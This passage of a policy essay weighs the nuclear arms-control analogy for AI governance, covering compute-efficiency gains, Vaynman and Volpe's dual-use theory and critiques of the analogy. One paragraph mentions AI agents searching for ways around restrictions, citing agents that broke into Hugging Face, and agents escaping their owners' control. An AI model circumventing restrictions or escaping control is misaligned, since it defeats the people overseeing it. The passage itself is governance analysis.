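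An AI breakthrough may also be hard to detect, because a company can train a far more capable model without releasing debris into the atmosphere, as the first Soviet nuclear test did. American aircraft collected that debris in 1949, but analysts still disagreed about whether it came from a bomb, and President Truman seems to have doubted it for years.

AI also changes much faster than treaties do. Serious negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1965, and it took effect five years later. If AI training becomes six times as efficient every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls over five years by a factor of

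6⁵ ≈ 7,800.

Under the slower estimate, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, the factor is still about 180. If negotiators set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of such talks, developers could match a model trained at that limit with between 1.3 × 10²² and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the end. Physics prevents bomb designers from making similar savings in plutonium, so the IAEA can use the same rough quantities for decades.

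People agree less about the dangers of AI than about those of nuclear weapons, partly because AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima. Panda suspects that it may never cause one, because its effects could spread gradually, like those of electricity. This makes it harder to repeat the campaign against nuclear fallout, whose supporters could point to strontium in children's teeth. But shared fear achieved less in the nuclear age than people often assume. The Baruch Plan failed while the memory of Hiroshima was fresh, and Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the bombings convinced leaders to stop proliferation.

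Finally, AI agents can act on their own, unlike warheads. The coded lock on an American nuclear weapon only has to stop unauthorised people, but an AI agent can itself search for a way around a restriction, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Deterrence and taboos work through people's fear of retaliation or disgrace. They might restrain the governments and companies that run AI agents, but they give little protection against an agent its owner no longer controls.

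### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a general theory of which technologies rivals can agree to limit. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they distinguish between kinds of dual use on two scales.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both uses require the same production steps, how owners deploy the equipment, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to tell them apart.

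*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors checking one thing learn about many others. The two scales explain when the trade-off between transparency and security, which Vaynman described in earlier work with Coe, becomes too severe for an agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits, which satellites could check | Warships: limits, which national intelligence could check |
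| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: no limits |

Nuclear technology scores low on both scales. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so outsiders need inspectors to tell which it is doing. But most nuclear sites do little except generate power, make fuel or serve the weapons programme, so an inspector in a fuel plant learns almost nothing about a country's conventional weapons or its banks. Governments could therefore accept close inspection.

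Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart, and the technology is highly integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". The same model can summarise medical records or plan an air strike, and its owner can switch between these uses in seconds. Inspectors would need to look closely at software and data that also reveal military plans and trade secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory to AI in this way and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

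The theory fits the historical record well, but its forecast for AI is less certain than it looks. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 kinds of weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that only make weapons work better, such as electricity and microprocessors. AI mostly belongs in that group. No international agreement limits those technologies, which seems to support the forecast, but governments also had little reason to want one.

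How much distinguishability matters also depends on the rule. The Baruch Plan would have banned all national uranium mines, so it would have mattered little whether inspectors could tell military mines from civilian ones. Similarly, if two governments had to declare every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones, but they would still see other secrets in the data centre.

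A technology's place on the scales can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. By the 1970s its missiles sat in silos and its spacecraft launched from well-known pads, which made limits on missiles easier to check. Satellites moved the other way. Once the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

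In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This could work for openly military products, but an army that wanted to cheat could use a civilian model, perhaps one it had downloaded.

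### The argument over the analogy

The AI Frontiers essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. It also argues that even an old bomb gives a country a sudden strategic advantage, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a good reason not to expect one decisive moment of proliferation. It also makes delaying other countries more valuable with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a country that is always a year behind in AI always has a weaker product, even though one that gets the bomb ten years late still has the bomb. The exception is a specific dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, which may matter as soon as a model has it.

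Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, another nuclear scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made a broader case in September 2026 in a Foreign Affairs article, "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy". They accept that nuclear history can inspire ideas but deny that it offers a template. They point to differences between the technologies and also argue that the analogy exaggerates how well nuclear control worked. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, lists their examples. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after becoming democracies.

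They also credit luck for the absence of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, and American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons were there, according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for 81 years (0.99⁸¹). The absence of nuclear war therefore doesn't show that the annual risk was below 1 percent, and even a 1 percent risk would be alarming.

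Their point about pressure weakens the analogy less. If inspections worked best when a powerful state backed them with threats and guarantees, that suggests an international AI agency would achieve little unless the US and Chinese governments both wanted it to succeed.

Hatz, who reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age, argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, as when one group combined theories of arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety may increase risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. An analogy can also warn against past mistakes or make bold proposals respectable. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

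This defence is convincing for research but less so for politics. A scholar can borrow the idea of deterrence without the rest of the nuclear analogy, but a politician who calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI probably also wants the race and the secrecy. Hatz's case for continuing to criticise the analogy is strongest in politics, because policymakers already use the analogy.

Critics of the comparison sometimes oversimplify nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero write of "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and treat reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, although Japan and Britain have reprocessed fuel from civilian reactors. Röhrlich answers that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line lay. Governments drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation, and chose instruments they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. The 3.67 percent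 limit on Iran's enrichment, for instance, was a negotiated compromise. Governments could negotiate lines for AI too, but they would have more trouble finding something as measurable as enrichment to base them on.

### Which lessons survive

The nuclear lessons that carry over best concern how governments behave. Those that depend on the properties of uranium need changing or fail.

| Nuclear lesson | For AI | Reason |
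|---|---|---|
| Rivals reject a plan that preserves one side's lead | Carries over | Governments' interests have not changed |
| Catching a violator does not guarantee a remedy | Carries over | Other governments must still agree to act |
| Hotlines can keep an accident from becoming a crisis | Carries over | They require no inspections |
| Control the scarce input | Needs changing | Chips are scarce, but developers need fewer of them each year for the same ability |
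| Keep accounts of the material | Needs changing | Inspectors must also learn what the chips have calculated |
| Offer civilian benefits in return for restraint | Needs changing | Companies already sell AI widely, so the offer must be something scarcer |
| Let governments make the treaty | Needs changing | It must also bind companies and foreign data centres |
| Write a fixed quantity into a treaty | Fails | Better methods soon make the number obsolete |
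| Reverse the spread by dismantling | Fails | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Count on the buyer's lack of skill | Fails for published models | The file contains the ability |

Some writers have suggested how to adapt the nuclear lessons that need changing. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind proposed a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. This bargain offers something scarcer than ordinary access to AI, but it will lose its appeal if Huawei can eventually supply the same customers. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a model for governing private companies, because it makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

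Klyman and Piliero also recommend that states limit what they do with AI where they cannot limit the technology itself. As a precedent, they cite the promise that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. Such rules avoid most of the inspection problem, because the victim can look for the effects of a breach without entering the other country's data centres. The drawback is that the victim detects the breach only after the damage is done, which is tolerable for stolen designs but not for a biological attack.

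The regulation of nuclear power stations may be a better model than the control of bombs, because a government already has authority over companies in its own territory. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Hatz describes proposals that would require AI developers, like reactor operators, to show that their risks are below a set level, pay for accidents and carry insurance. However, reactor engineers can calculate how often a pump or valve will fail, while AI developers have no comparable way to estimate how often a new model will do something dangerous.
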